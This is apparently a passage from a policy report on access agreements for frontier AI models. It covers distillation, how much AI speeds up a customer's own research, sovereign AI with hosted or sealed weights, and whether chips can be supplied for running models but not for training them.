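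Critics of the Theft Act think it relies too heavily on breaches of private terms of service, which companies can change whenever they like. They also object that the government could publicly name an offender largely on an AI company's word (何, 2026, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*). They would rather the act targeted deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. That narrower definition would also exclude the many researchers who distil models openly.

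### A customer whose identity is known

A state that joins an access agreement does not need fake accounts. The supplier knows which ministries and companies are using the model, can give each its own account, and can hold the government responsible for all of them. The agreement can ban training on the model's answers outright, or allow it only for small models in local languages, and a recipient that cheats risks losing the service. The agreement can also let inspectors examine the recipient's training data, which no provider could demand of a disguised customer.

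Knowing the customer makes some other defences less useful, though. Anthropic lists high volume, repetitive requests and a focus on a few subjects as signs that a customer is collecting outputs to copy a model, but a tax office processing millions of similar forms would show all three. Volume limits don't help much either. Suppose 50,000 civil servants each make 20 requests a day and get 2,000 tokens per answer. They would generate 2 billion tokens a day, and in two days would have the 4 billion that Epoch AI thinks it takes to distil DeepSeek-R1.

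Most of those tokens would be letters and summaries, which teach a student much less than worked solutions to hard problems. A supplier could therefore monitor universities and software companies more closely than the tax office. But these customers benefit most from a strong model, and a government may have good reasons, such as audits and public-records laws, to keep all the answers they receive. A state could honour the agreement for years, then leave it and be free to train on a large archive of answers. The supplier can reduce this risk only by limiting what it offers from the start, or by retaining some control over the computing power the state would need for training.

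To detect copying, the supplier also has to read much of the traffic, which can be very sensitive. In requests that Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot relayed to Claude, the company found working passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage from cameras outside Chinese military sites. A government considering an access agreement would have to assume that the supplier could see its secrets too.

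## Does using a frontier model speed up the user's own AI research?

A customer can get closer to the frontier by using the model as a programmer and research assistant for its own AI work, even if it doesn't copy the model's answers. Studies suggest that AI now speeds up programming, though probably by less than its users believe. It helps less with research that needs judgement. The speedup matters only for customers that already have researchers and chips, but this use is very hard to block because the requests look like ordinary programming.

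### Why research help looks like ordinary programming

Much of an AI developer's daily work is software. Its engineers write training programs, spread the work over many chips, find out why runs crash and test the resulting model. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, point out that better coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision) speed up AI development, for example by generating training data, building infrastructure and automating tests.

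Frontier models have become much more useful for AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes people copying short pieces of code from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, then handing whole files to coding agents. In July 2026, OpenAI said its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks.

Suppose an engineer asks an AI model why a training program keeps running out of memory on eight chips. The engineer might work for a hospital building a model to read scans or for a laboratory testing a small version of a frontier model, and the answer would be the same. The laboratory also doesn't need to send the huge number of similar requests that can reveal distillation. A rule against training on the AI model's answers wouldn't apply either, because the laboratory is running the code it receives rather than training on it.

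If the supplier closes the account, the laboratory keeps the finished code, the results of its experiments and any models it has trained.

### How much time it could save

If AI speeds up a share *f* of research work by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed rises by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose AI makes half the work five times faster, so f = 0.5 and s = 5. A project that used to take 10 days now takes six, five for the unassisted half and one for the assisted half, which is 1.67 times faster. At that rate, a laboratory that was 24 months away from a dangerous capability would get there in about 14.

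| Share of work that AI speeds up | Arrival if that work is 5 times faster | Arrival if that work takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18.2 months | 16.8 months |
| 50% | 14.4 months | 12 months |
| 80% | 8.6 months | 4.8 months |

Extending AI's help to more of the work saves far more time than speeding up the part it already helps with, a rule known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at Anthropic, where human review became the constraint as Claude produced more code.

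The formula simplifies research to a fixed list of tasks done one after another. It also assumes the speed-up stays constant for the whole period, although newer models would probably increase it.

### Why scarce chips limit the gain

Researchers have to test most ideas by training models, and writing code faster doesn't make the chips run faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

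If a laboratory spends 70% of its time waiting for experiments, AI can speed up at most the other 30%. The table then gives an arrival time of about 18 months, which even a perfect programming assistant would shorten only to about 17 months.

A good assistant might also reduce the number of experiments a laboratory needs by catching a bug before a run starts or suggesting a smaller test. Nobody knows to what extent better research labour can replace chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite one inconclusive attempt to measure this from price changes.

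### Why a recipient can become dangerous sooner without catching up

The supplier uses its own models too, so access may not help the recipient catch up. But a supplier that worries about a particular capability, such as designing a weapon, also cares how soon the recipient gets it.

Suppose that without AI help the supplier would reach the dangerous capability in 12 months and the recipient in 24. If both work 1.67 times faster, the supplier gets there in about seven months and the recipient in about 14. The recipient still has twice as much work to do as the supplier, so in that sense it hasn't caught up. But it reaches the dangerous capability almost 10 months earlier than it would have without AI help, and defenders have about seven months to prepare after the supplier gets there, instead of 12.

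The supplier might gain more from AI than the recipient, since it has more chips and can use models it hasn't released. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap between developers with plenty of compute and those without. In April 2026, it described the gains so far as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. If the supplier worked 2.5 times faster, it would arrive in under five months, more than nine months ahead of the recipient. The recipient would still arrive after 14 months instead of 24.

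### What AI does for programmers

In the best-known experiment, AI slowed experienced software developers down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, gave 16 developers 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI. Those tasks took 19% longer, although the developers believed afterwards that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

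That result is now mainly useful as a warning about self-reports, because the trial used AI tools from early 2025. METR, the research group that ran it, began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the original trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect.

METR considers even these results unreliable. Many developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial probably missed the people and tasks that benefit most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is likely larger.

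*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has much more data but no random assignment. It covers a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The data include 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The paper compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and uses colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same month to remove company-wide trends.

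Output per active developer rose 2.09-fold. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI itself raised output 1.46-fold, with most of that gain building up gradually as developers used the tools more. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The added code also had to be reviewed. The number of changes per reviewer doubled, and humans reviewed only 68% of changes, down from 89%. Each developer reversed more earlier changes than before, but reversals didn't rise as a share of all changes. That share is a crude measure of quality, though, and in an AI laboratory an unnoticed mistake could waste weeks of expensive computing.

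If programming is half of a laboratory's work and becomes 1.46 times faster, the formula gives an overall speed-up of 1.19. The dangerous capability that was 24 months away would then arrive in about 20 months, instead of the 14 in the earlier example. The speed-up could be larger with today's models. It could also be larger for a new research program, since He and colleagues found larger gains in newer code. But they consider this company close to a best case, because it paid for unlimited use of the tools.

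### What people and companies report about themselves

Self-reported gains are larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking how much AI had increased the value of their work and how much faster it had made them. The median answers were 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording, and 3 times for speed. The speed gain may be larger because AI helps people with tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an attractive display for their data. METR's staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

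In a survey published by Anthropic, its employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. If both figures are right, the formula implies that Claude made the assisted work about 2.25 times faster. More than a quarter of the assisted work was on tasks employees wouldn't otherwise have done, so the effect on Anthropic's main research was probably smaller.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard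 method and the risk of using AI to judge AI's work.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done, though Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the result the "clearest indication yet" that AI can speed up the development of future models. If the 26% once took 26% of the company's time and now took none, Anthropic would be only 1.35 times as fast, plus whatever it gains on work that people and Claude do together. Anthropic also said in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration, though this too is the company's own assessment.

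METR's outside review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, questions how Anthropic judged this risk in its February 2026 risk report. It notes that getting well-calibrated answers from staff surveys is difficult, and criticises the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. A supplier that waited for full automation before restricting customers could therefore act too late.

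### Can AI do the research itself?

Programming is only part of AI research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the rest by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credit. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

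The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested promising ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and abandoned their most ambitious aims within 10 hours. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning it. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

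Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. The agents also had to work alone, whereas in a real laboratory a researcher could have told them that the dataset was too small. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents can't replace researchers than that agents can't help researchers.

Some evidence suggests that AI's research judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This is another figure from the model's developer. If it holds up, AI could soon speed up a larger share of research work, which matters more in the formula than faster programming.

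### Could the gains start to feed themselves?

Better AI can speed up the research that produces the next AI. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong this effect would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without any more people or chips.

They measure capability with the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. They estimate that making training about 2.7 times more efficient adds 6.5 points to a model's score, and that efficiency and the research effort behind it have both grown roughly threefold a year. For the process to sustain itself, each extra ECI point would then have to increase research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%.

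Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive by the time of Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the gain per point is probably below 9%. But they expect the effect of each point to grow as models improve, and they stress that the calculation is rough.

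Accelerating progress might be hard to recognise at first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research as a series of development cycles and finds that improvements can start to compound across cycles before progress visibly speeds up. Progress can also be rapid without compounding.

If a customer only rents a model, its discoveries don't improve that model, so its research gets another boost only when the supplier releases a better one. Once the customer's own models are good enough to help with its research, its discoveries can improve the models it uses, and it can keep benefiting from them after the supplier cuts off its access.

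### What the recipient must already have

Access to a frontier model speeds up AI research only for users who already do some, so a government that does none and uses the model for tax letters gets no speedup. A country that is 20 years from the frontier at its current pace would still need 12 years if access made its research 1.67 times as fast.

The recipient needs skilled staff, because people still have to choose good questions and notice bad answers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and the more they knew about the subject, the more work the agent did for each instruction. An experienced laboratory would therefore get more from the same account than a new laboratory would.

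The recipient also needs suitable training data and enough chips to run experiments. A model can help clean data or write practice problems, but it can't supply records that the recipient doesn't have. A supplier that provided chips for training along with access to the model would remove one of the main limits on the speed-up.

Few countries have the staff, data and chips to speed up their own AI research with a frontier model, so a supplier can probably ignore research acceleration for most recipients for now. China is the obvious exception, because its developers already have the staff, the data and a good number of chips.

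### Limiting research help

A supplier could refuse to serve AI developers. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on sales in China to companies more than 50% owned by firms based in unsupported countries, wherever they operate. Because this rule is based on ownership, it excludes a Chinese-owned shop but allows an AI laboratory owned and based in a supported country. To exclude AI developers, an access agreement would need a rule about AI development itself, which would be awkward to apply to a company like Alibaba that has many ordinary businesses as well as an AI laboratory.

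Developers can evade a ban through resellers, as they do for distillation. But they may be less willing to use resellers for research help, because they would have to send their unreleased training code through a company they have little reason to trust.

A developer barred from using a frontier model can still use an open-weight model or its own. Suppose that model makes half of the developer's research three times faster, while the frontier model would make the same half five times faster. The developer then reaches the dangerous capability in 16 months instead of 14.4, so even a perfectly enforced ban gains the supplier less than two months. The ban would gain much more time if the frontier model could take over whole research projects and the alternatives could not. If the frontier model made 80% of the work five times faster, the developer would reach the capability in 8.6 months with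 access, as the table shows, and the ban would delay it by more than seven months.

Refusing particular tasks would let a supplier keep serving companies that do both AI research and other work. A coding agent often has access to a customer's whole program, which reveals more about its purpose than a single question would. A program that trains a language model on 10,000 chips is easy to recognize as AI research. But most useful experiments are much smaller, and an expert can divide a project into harmless-looking pieces. There seems to be no public measurement of how many such projects a filter would catch or how much ordinary work it would block.

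The supplier could instead slow research down by limiting how many agents each customer runs at once. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at a time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. A ministry could do a lot with a few hundred agents. A cap would prevent a recipient from automating research on Anthropic's scale, though a small team of experts could still get good advice. Large software companies would also lose some of the benefit.

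Another option is to keep the newest model internal, or offer it only to selected customers, as Anthropic does with its Mythos models. Epoch AI mentions this as a way to hold back rivals with less compute. If a supplier did this while still using the model for its own research, it would pull further ahead. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid acceleration could turn small differences in technical skill into large differences in power. A state that had given up its own frontier programme in return for access might reasonably object to this.

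Delaying a model's release still gives everyone the model eventually, but it postpones dangerous capability by less than the length of the delay. Suppose the recipient already works 1.5 times as fast with an older model as it would with none, and the new one would raise that to 1.67 times. During a six-month delay, it completes work that would have taken nine months without a model, instead of 10. It reaches the dangerous capability 15 months after the delay begins instead of 14.4, so the six-month delay postpones the danger by less than three weeks. If the new model would have made research 2.8 times as fast, the same delay would postpone the danger by nearly three months.

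In June, the US government briefly suspended foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This is the closest precedent for a government imposing such a delay, though the government was concerned about misuse rather than research acceleration. A laboratory that could fall back on an older model would have lost at most a few days of research.

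## Why do governments want model weights on their own soil, and would a hosted service do?

Most safeguards against copying and misuse depend on the supplier keeping the weights and monitoring how customers use the model. Governments have good reasons to dislike this. The supplier could read state secrets while looking for signs of copying, and its power to close a rival's account would also let it close a ministry's.

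Many governments therefore want models that run on machines in their territory, a goal often called "sovereign AI". A hosted service can still largely address their concerns about secrecy and foreign courts, and it can adapt a model to much local work. But no arrangement that withholds the weights can guarantee a government continued access to its model or teach its engineers how to build one.

### The reasons governments give

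Governments' goals for sovereign AI include protecting citizens' data, preserving culture, growing the economy and strengthening national security. The Atlantic Council's *Sovereign remedies* points out that each goal requires a different level of domestic control.

Some government work is too secret to send to a company's servers. In August 2025 Google began general sales of an "air-gapped" version of its Gemini models, which runs on machines with no outside connection, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* names three Singaporean government bodies among the early customers, including the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, a defence agency.

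An ordinary API can't offer this much secrecy. A customer can encrypt stored files so that nobody else can open them, but a model has to process a request in readable form to answer it. Protected hardware can hide the request even from the company's own staff, but it would also stop them from looking for misuse or copying.

Foreign law is a separate worry, because a court can demand data from the company that controls it, wherever the servers are. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. He said he couldn't, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that he also said no such transfer had ever happened, but that Microsoft must comply with valid American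 requests.

A French National Assembly inquiry questioned Microsoft, Google and Amazon under oath in May 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), Microsoft France's president said the company had never disclosed a French public body's data to foreign authorities, and mentioned one case involving a private company in the past three years. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked repeatedly whether the companies would obey an American judge once they had exhausted their appeals. Google's representative said the company complied with court orders. Microsoft and Amazon described their legal challenges and technical barriers but did not answer yes or no.

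Such disclosures seem rare, though secrecy rules make this hard to check. Microsoft says it can't supply readable data if only the customer has the encryption key, or if an independent French operator runs the cloud. A hosted service can therefore address this worry, but just moving an American company's servers to France isn't enough.

Governments also fear losing access to a hosted service. Washington suspended foreign access to Fable 5 in June, and Leicht (2026) wrote in *The Moonshot* that this made allies "mere collateral damage" of a domestic decision. The French inquiry also discussed Nicolas Guillou, a judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States has sanctioned. Google's representative confirmed that Guillou couldn't open a Gmail account.

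Local machines aren't always safer. Amazon told the inquiry that in 2022 it helped Ukraine move more than 10 petabytes of government data out of reach of Russian strikes. A second supplier can also keep a service going. Thoughtworks' *Sovereign AI addresses the wrong dependency* describes a team that relied on Fable for coding and switched to OpenAI's Codex within hours. But a single US order could cover both suppliers.

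Governments also want models that suit their languages and laws. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops the Sea-Lion models for Southeast Asian languages and built the 2025 versions on open-weight models from Google and Alibaba. In Britain, the AI company Cosine is working with banks and the defence company BAE Systems on a model called Lumen Sovereign, partly to meet British regulatory requirements. Thoughtworks reports £500 million in government funding.

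Finally, some governments want to develop AI skills at home. Egypt's draft policy aims to create more than 250 local AI companies and reduce AI imports, according to ICTworks' *Sovereign AI*. ICTworks is sceptical of such plans and points out that the loudest advocate of sovereign AI is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips. Many of those companies could build products on a hosted model, but their engineers wouldn't learn how to train a large model.

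### What suppliers offer instead of a copy

Suppliers have developed several arrangements between a plain API and a downloadable model.

| Arrangement | Example | Who holds the weights | Who controls the customer's data | What happens if the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local hosting by a foreign company | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon's operation in the EU | Amazon's European company manages security keys; customers can also use outside key holders | Amazon promises 12 months' notice |
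| National cloud using foreign technology | S3NS, run by Thales with Google's technology | Thales runs the machines; in May 2026 Google's full AI range was still to come | Thales and its customers, without Google | Thales promises to keep the service going for 12 months |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A private version of a model behind an API | The provider, including the adapted version | The provider has the uploaded training examples | The adapted version stops working |
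| Disconnected closed model | Gemini on a Cirrascale server | The local machine, in sealed form | The customer | The machine can keep running but gets no new versions |
| Open weights | Sea-Lion | The recipient | The recipient | The existing copy keeps working |

Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026. Only staff in Europe run it, and they have the full source code. Amazon told the French inquiry that the service could continue even if Europe lost its connection to the rest of the world. The inquiry's chair, Philippe Latombe, still asked for written evidence to dispel any suspicion of "souverain-washing", and asked what would happen if the US government ordered Amazon to stop the service. An order to stop immediately could conflict with Amazon's promise of 12 months' notice, and no court appears to have settled which would prevail.

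S3NS gives the foreign supplier less control. Thales, a French defence company whose largest shareholder is the French state, runs the service. Google owns 5% of S3NS and has a non-voting observer on its board. Google leaves each software update on an isolated server, and Thales decides whether to install it. Microsoft has a similar arrangement with Bleu, a cloud company owned by Orange and Capgemini, but has no stake in it.

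Thales also has access to the code behind Google's cloud services. If Google supplied Gemini on the same terms, the security of the weights would depend on Thales and the French government. For the purposes of an access agreement, this would be much closer to handing over the model than to hosting it.

Neither kind of cloud makes a country independent, because software needs constant repairs. The French cybersecurity agency estimates that attackers take five days on average to exploit a new flaw. But Microsoft's technology director told the inquiry that systems without updates would keep running, and that serious risks would build up on a timescale of half-years. These arrangements could therefore make a loss of service gradual instead of sudden, which gives a government time to move elsewhere.

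Chang (2026), in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, reports a similar criticism from Stanford researchers, who found that offers from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI often give countries more control over location and jurisdiction, but not over the underlying technology. Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race*, call such offers "sovereignty as a service". The criticism is fair if a government wants full independence, but many governments only need to keep their records out of reach of a foreign court.

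A government can also run an open-weight model on a domestic host, with no American cloud company involved. France's national health data platform, which had used Microsoft, has chosen the French company Scaleway, according to a witness in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 32* (2026). That decision was about storing data rather than running a frontier model. Scaleway would need the developer's permission to offer one.

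### What hosted fine-tuning can do

With hosted fine-tuning, a customer uploads examples of requests and the answers it wants. A tax office might send 5,000 questions from taxpayers, with replies that its lawyers have approved. The provider trains the model to produce similar answers, often by adding a small set of new weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The customer gets a name for its private version of the model, and its software uses that name to reach the model through the API. The customer never receives the new weights or the original ones.

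This works well for teaching a model a fixed format, a house style or the right official terms. It's less useful for teaching the law, because the law changes. A ministry can instead include the current statute with each request, so it doesn't have to retrain the model when the statute is amended.

Languages are harder. A few thousand examples can improve a model's style and vocabulary in a language it already knows fairly well, but they contain too little text to teach it a language it barely knows. At 500 words each, 5,000 examples hold 2.5 million words, while a national archive might hold billions.

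Someone who has the weights can train the model on the whole archive. They can also change how the model divides words into tokens, which hosted services don't normally let customers do. Models often split words from less common languages into many tokens, which makes every answer in those languages slower and more expensive.

Having the weights doesn't guarantee a better result, though. A closed frontier model may write better Thai or Hausa without fine-tuning than a small open model does with it. A fair test would adapt both with the same budget and have native speakers compare the outputs. A government that only wants good results should choose whichever model does better, and for widely spoken languages that may well be the hosted one.

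Hosted fine-tuning has its own problems. The customer has to show the provider its training examples, and may have to repeat the fine-tuning when the provider retires the original model. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, even when the customer doesn't intend it to.

### How sealed weights work

A typical design for sealing a closed model's weights has five steps:

1. The supplier encrypts the weights before sending them, so the file is useless without a key.
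2. The server sets up a protected area in its processor and AI chips, which the machine's owner and its operating system aren't supposed to be able to read.
3. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. This is called remote attestation.
4. The supplier's system checks the signature and the fingerprint. If the machine and its software are both on the approved list, it sends the key in a form that only the protected area can open.
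5. The protected area decrypts the weights and runs the model. Answers come out, but the weights stay inside.

A machine that never connects to a network needs another way to get approval. The supplier could load the model before delivery, or send someone with an approval stored on a physical device.

Google offers its air-gapped Gemini on hardware it supplies, according to Sambi (2026), a Google vice-president. Cirrascale, an American cloud company, also sells Gemini on a Dell server with eight Nvidia chips, which either Cirrascale or the customer can own. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, described the design in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The model exists only in temporary memory, so it disappears when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the protected area, the machine shuts down and has to go back to Cirrascale,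 Dell or Google. To update Gemini, the customer either connects the server briefly over a private line or swaps it for another.

These are a seller's claims about his own product, and VentureBeat reported no independent test of them. The design also creates a problem for governments that want continuity. A disconnected machine needs a way to restore its model after a power cut, and if that requires Google's help, the customer still depends on the company.

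*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) proposes a more ambitious design, in which chips check every job against agreed rules, encrypt weights so that only approved devices can use them, and permanently disable themselves if someone opens the case. The design is meant to leave even a highly sophisticated attacker no way around the checks without destroying the device. The goal was to have convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, but several of the parts listed in the proposal were still at an early stage of research.

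### Can the seal survive its owner?

In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research institute RAND identified 38 ways an attacker could steal weights and defined five levels of security, the highest of which would resist top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND thought reaching this level would require further research and help from national security agencies. It recommended protected hardware as one defence among many, alongside keeping fewer copies of the weights, limiting staff access and restricting how much data can leave the building.

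Most of those other defences assume that the developer controls the building. With sealed local weights, the recipient controls it, so the model's protection depends almost entirely on the chip.

Results since then are discouraging. In 2025, academic researchers extracted secrets from protected server processors by attaching equipment that cost under $1,000 to the machines' memory. One team recovered the secrets that processors use to sign their attestation reports. An attacker with such a secret could make an unprotected machine look like an approved one, and the supplier's system would then send it the key to the weights.

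Chipmakers replied that they hadn't designed these protections to stop physical attacks. That is reasonable for a cloud company that guards its own servers, but it leaves a supplier exposed if it ships them to a foreign government. Some sealed systems could be harder to open. AI chips have their main memory inside the same package as the processor, where it is much harder to reach, and a tamper-resistant case would make access harder still. But protected AI servers usually depend on an ordinary processor too, and a weakness there can undermine the security of the whole machine.

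*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against physical attack by well-resourced opponents, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

A state also has time to buy similar servers and practise on them, ruining as many as it likes before it touches the one that holds the model. It needs to succeed only once. If a supplier placed 100 sealed machines abroad and each had a 1% chance of being opened in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing the weights that year would be 63%.

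Inspections could help, as they do with sealed equipment in other industries. A missing machine or a broken case is good evidence that the recipient has cheated, but the recipient may already have taken the weights by the time an inspector finds it.

Sealing the weights also doesn't stop a recipient from training another model on the sealed model's answers. A sealed server that produced 5,000 tokens a second for all its users combined would take just over nine days to produce the 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates are needed to distil DeepSeek-R1. If the server is disconnected, the supplier can't see this happening or compare accounts to find a pattern. The supplier could build filters and a daily limit into the sealed software, or have inspectors check a protected log, but it couldn't respond quickly to a new technique. A disconnected sealed model may therefore be easier to distil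 than the same model behind an API, even if its weights can't be stolen.

A recipient that breaks the seal gains only the model's lead over the best open-weight model, plus any dangerous skills that open models lack. A cautious supplier could supply sealed copies of models with a modest lead and keep the ones it worries about most in its own data centres.

### Ending access

A provider can close an API within hours, but it can't recall weights once someone has copied them. At one byte per weight, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, takes up 2.8 terabytes, which someone could copy over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in a little over six hours. A thief wouldn't necessarily need a huge data centre to run a stolen model, since Cirrascale says the full version of Gemini runs on a single eight-chip server.

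Sealed weights fall somewhere in between, depending on how the supplier sets them up. Google's representative told the French inquiry that nobody can cut off its air-gapped service because it's already disconnected. That reassures a government worried about continuity, but it also means the supplier can't enforce an agreement by threatening to withdraw the service.

The supplier can regain some control through what O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, where a chip works only with a valid digital licence. To end access, the supplier stops renewing the licence. The machine also needs a clock that its owner can't turn back, or the owner could keep the licence from expiring.

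No arrangement can fully satisfy both sides, because the recipient wants a model that nobody abroad can switch off and the supplier wants to be able to switch it off. A one-year licence is a sensible compromise. The recipient couldn't lose its model overnight, and the supplier would know that access would end within a year. But a government expelled for cheating could go on using the model for up to 12 months.

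### What governments still can't get

A government doesn't need weights it can copy to protect secret data and guard against foreign legal demands. A sealed, disconnected machine is enough if the government controls the building and the network, because the machine then can't send anything out, even if its software is malicious. For less sensitive work, a hosted service can be enough if a domestic company runs it or protected hardware hides the requests.

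Governments don't need the weights for most everyday adaptation either. Hosted fine-tuning can adapt a model to official letters, legal terms and widely spoken languages. It can't replace long training on a national archive for a language the model handles very poorly.

A government can only partly guarantee its continued access to a supplier's model. It can get a year's notice, a second supplier and a machine that runs without a connection. But it can't be sure of keeping a model whose licence someone else renews, and it can't repair or improve that model after the supplier leaves. For defence and other essential services, these limits may justify keeping an open-weight model ready, even if it's worse than the hosted one.

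Domestic skill is the hardest of these goals to meet without sharing the weights, because engineers learn to build models by training them, taking them apart and finding out what goes wrong. A supplier could offer a hosted frontier model for everyday work and help engineers learn on an older open-weight one. Anyone can already download the older model, so sharing it would give away little, and the country could fall back on it if it lost access to the hosted one. But some of what the engineers learned would also help them build a frontier model. Whether they could build one would then depend largely on how many chips they had for training.

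## Can computing power be supplied for running models but not for training them?

A supplier can make it hard to train a large model on the chips it provides, but it can't reliably stop a determined customer while leaving the chips useful for running models. The same chips can do both, and training now involves running models a great deal. The United States has mostly avoided distinguishing between the two uses. Its November 2026 rule limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad, whether they use it to train models or run them.

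### How the two workloads differ

To write one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so inference takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. Training does the same calculation and then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, which takes about 4 more. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that makes 200 billion operations to write a token and 600 billion to train on one. (Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only those count.)

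You can't tell from a chip's arithmetic whether it is training a model or running one, because both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Memory use is a better clue. At 2 bytes per parameter, the 100-billion-parameter model takes up 200 gigabytes (GB), which fits on three of Nvidia's H100 chips. Training usually has to store the changes and their running averages as well, which brings the total to around 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,600 GB. That requires at least 20 H100s.

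Training and inference also differ in how much the chips communicate. In a large training run, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and its own share of the training text. After every step, the groups average their changes so that the copies stay identical. In inference, each group handles requests from its own users and needs to exchange little data with the others, and the data leaving the building is mostly text.

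### Capping the links between chips

A simple control based on this difference would let chips communicate quickly within a small group but slowly with everything else. For example, each group's outside connection could be capped at 1 gigabit per second, the speed of a fast home connection. To average the changes to 100 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, a group sends about 200 GB and receives about as much at each training step. Moving those 400 GB would take about 53 minutes, so communication alone would take about ten years in a run of 100,000 steps.

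But the groups don't have to synchronise after every step. If each trains separately for 500 steps and then compresses its accumulated changes to a quarter of their size, the run needs only 200 exchanges of about 13 minutes each, or less than two days of communication in total. The table shows how both methods fare under stricter caps, and how many eight-chip servers could send their text through the same link if each generated 5,000 tokens a second.

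| Cap on the link | Synchronising every step | Every 500 steps, with fourfold compression | Servers whose text would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 10 years | 2 days | about 6,000 |
| 100 megabits per second | 100 years | 19 days | about 600 |
| 10 megabits per second | 1,000 years | 6 months | about 60 |
| 1 megabit per second | 10,000 years | 5 years | about 6 |

Researchers have shown savings of this size, though on models well below the frontier. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on eight groups of chips that synchronised every 500 steps, and it matched one trained the ordinary way. Their largest model had only 400 million parameters. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, on machines spread over three continents. The machines synchronised every 100 steps and sent each number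 in 8 bits instead of 32. Together, these changes cut communication 400-fold. Covenant-72B (2026), with 72 billion parameters, was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that run took about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, roughly an eighth of what Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1.

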